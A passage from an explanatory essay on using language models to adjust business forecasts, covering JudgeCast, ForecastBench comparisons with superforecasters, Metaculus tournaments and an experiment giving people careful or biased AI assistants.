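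JudgeCast resembles the methods that asked planners only whether an event was coming or which way a forecast should move, except that the language model also chooses the size of the change. Kwon and colleagues tested it on hourly electricity prices in five markets, electricity demand, and daily sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann. It had the lowest errors on all seven datasets. On average, its mean squared error was 16.7% lower than that of the best alternative for each dataset, and its mean absolute error was 6.5% lower. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so most of the benefit probably came from avoiding them.

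Separating the two judgments accounted for only a small part of this. On the electricity prices it reduced squared error by 3.4% when the system had no stored cases, and on the Rossmann sales it made the error slightly larger. How the system built up its stored cases mattered more. On the Rossmann data, keeping the original labels whenever they had led to a helpful correction raised squared error by 59% compared with keeping no cases, while keeping the reworked cases from steps 4 and 5 lowered it by 29%. A correction can evidently help once and still be a poor example to follow, and this presumably also applies to the past successes that human planners remember.

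Kwon and colleagues also gave the outside information directly to Chronos-2. In the German electricity market, the baseline's mean squared error was 224 without this information. JudgeCast reduced it to 159, but Chronos-2 with direct inputs reduced it to 73. JudgeCast did better in this market only when the researchers corrupted one input by shifting the wind and solar figures by 12 hours, which gave errors of 186 for JudgeCast and 196 for direct inputs. On three other datasets, covering COVID-19 cases in Britain, grocery orders and retail sales, direct inputs made the forecasts worse, while JudgeCast improved them by a few per cent.

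Regular, reliable inputs may therefore be more useful inside the forecasting model, as with the column for known events described earlier. A language model is more useful when the inputs are unreliable or the forecasting model handles them badly. But all these datasets supplied the outside information in complete columns of figures, so JudgeCast never had to find information about upcoming unusual events itself.

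### Language models against superforecasters

Questions about world events are a better test of whether language models can gather loose information and judge what it means. *ForecastBench*, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting such events. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

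In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test of whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave a *p*-value of 0.41, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a modest difference in either direction.

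Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) replied that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The AI systems answered later questions, and the institute warns that its statistical method for comparing their forecasts with those from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

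Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices that ForecastBench supplies with its market questions. Earlier forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment contrasts this with a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market while superforecasters beat it. In September 2025, for example, the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the AI system briefly went below 90%. The cut happened, but a forecaster who always says 100% will beat a less certain one whenever the event occurs.

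### How much of the score comes from the market price

A supplied market price is in effect a baseline forecast, and a forecaster who departs from it is making a correction. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works out what ForecastBench's scores look like from this point of view. The benchmark converts the Brier score *B*, after adjusting it for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

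index = (1 − √*B*) × 100

Someone who answers 50% to every question has a Brier score of 0.25, and therefore an index of 50. Dominus's figures for August 2026 are:

| Forecasts on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The supplied price, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

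Without the price, ForecastBench's own test models did little better than guessing 50% every time. With the price they did much better, but they would have done better still by copying it, so their corrections had negative forecast value added. These models lacked the leading systems' search tools, so their results are a poor guide to how well Cassi could forecast without a price.

The main result Dominus reports is that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. The test is somewhat unfair to the entries because it compares them with the market price ten days after the one supplied, when the market had more information. In a fairer comparison with the supplied price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries still did no better than copying it.

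The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Copying market prices therefore doesn't explain why Cassi tied with the superforecasters. But the tie means less for a company forecasting next week's cereal sales, because there is no prediction market for those.

### Tournaments with fresh human forecasts

Newer tournaments avoid some of these problems. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on live questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the AI systems. A negative score means that the AI team did worse. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the tournament that summer. The *p*-value for the summer gap was 0.935,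 so there is no evidence that the professionals were still ahead.

The choice of AI systems mattered. In the summer, a team of all 274 systems scored −12.08. Individual professionals also did better than the team score suggests. Four of the ten beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

AI systems have also begun to win open competitions. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an *Economist* article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, reports that they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. It cautions that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the cup covered only four months. It also reports that a superforecaster prediction costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI system's costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. As with Meehl's clerk and equation,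 the cheaper method can be the better choice even if it is no more accurate.

Speed and wide reading seem to be the AI systems' main advantages. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, mentions that Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The author also finds that agents can't open some web pages and sometimes misapply probability or are too confident.

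The questions in these tournaments are mostly about whether something will happen. A planner more often needs to know what will happen if something else does, such as how many customers the shop will lose if the road closes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but remained behind the top superforecasters, and were preparing a new test. Predicting the effect of a company's own decision is harder still, because past sales may not show cause and effect.

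### Giving people an assistant

A company could also keep its human forecasters and give them a language model to consult. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI instead of choosing between them. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with 991 members of the public.

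In November 2023, the participants predicted six quantities for the end of December, including the number of commercial flights in operation, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo that was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had a weaker model that refused to make forecasts.

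When the researchers asked the biased assistant directly, its estimate for migrants was 471% too high, while the careful assistant's was 20% too high. Yet people who used the biased assistant had average errors 28% smaller than the control group's, and those who used the careful one had errors 24% smaller. The difference between the two groups of users was not significant.

Much of this odd result came from the Bitcoin question. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, so they answered far too low. People who used the biased assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer. Leaving out that question changes the results. The table shows errors relative to how much the control group's errors varied, so only the comparisons are meaningful.

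| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error, without Bitcoin | Median-based error, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the careful assistant reduced the average error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. But the biased assistant nearly doubled the median-based error, which the researchers used to judge the accuracy of the group as a whole. Wild guesses have little effect on a median. The biased assistant may have stopped some people from making wild guesses while making less extreme forecasts worse, which would fit both results.

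Schoenegger and colleagues chose to drop the Bitcoin question after seeing the results, and six questions are very few. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it can't show that any assistant was better than none. It also doesn't show how an assistant would affect experienced planners, who rarely make absurd guesses about their own products. For them, the rise in the median-based error may be the more relevant warning, and a company that looked only at average errors would have concluded that the biased assistant was harmless.

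### What is left for the human planner

If a planner's main contribution is knowing when Spring Festival falls or reading about a strike, a language model can probably do the same for far more products. None of these studies compared a language model's corrections with planners' corrections on the same sales, so it's still unclear which would be more accurate. But planners' corrections at several companies have added little or no accuracy on average, so a language model wouldn't have to improve the forecasts much to match them.

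The European grocer's planners did best when they had information the system lacked. A language model could find some of that information online, such as local events, but it has no access to what a supplier told the buyer in private unless somebody passes it on. A shop manager can also learn from regular customers that their office is moving, months before any announcement.

Companies therefore need a way for people to supply such facts and for the system to give them proper weight. Trip.com instructs its agent to rank a user's request below past sales as evidence, and to assign the lowest confidence level, 0.3, to a correction supported only by a user's instruction. This is sensible protection against hunches, but it could lead the agent to discount a real broken-leg cue. If an airline manager knows that half of next week's flights will be cancelled, last year's sales for that week are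 almost irrelevant. The manager should be able to attach the cancellation order as evidence and have the system treat it differently from an opinion.

People also keep authority over the decision. A language model can calculate how much bread to order once the owner has decided that a missed sale is, say, three times as costly as an unsold sandwich, but the owner has to make that choice and live with the result. Liao and colleagues suggest that future versions of their system ask users to approve high-impact revisions, which would fit this division of work.

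Somebody also has to check the agent's corrections. A planner who misreads the date of a holiday may spoil a few dozen forecasts before noticing, while an agent could repeat the same mistake across 3,000 products in minutes. The log helps trace the mistake, but a plausible reason recorded there doesn't prove that the correction was right. Kwon and colleagues make a similar point about JudgeCast, whose labels can produce the right number without describing the true causes.

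Because the baseline is fixed, the company can measure the agent's forecast value added in the same way as a person's. It could also withhold a random share of the agent's corrections, as Zalando did with its managers' price changes, to measure their effect on profit. Averaging the agent's forecast with a person's can't safely replace these checks, because the best weights are unstable. For the largest corrections, a planner should write down her own estimate before she sees the agent's.
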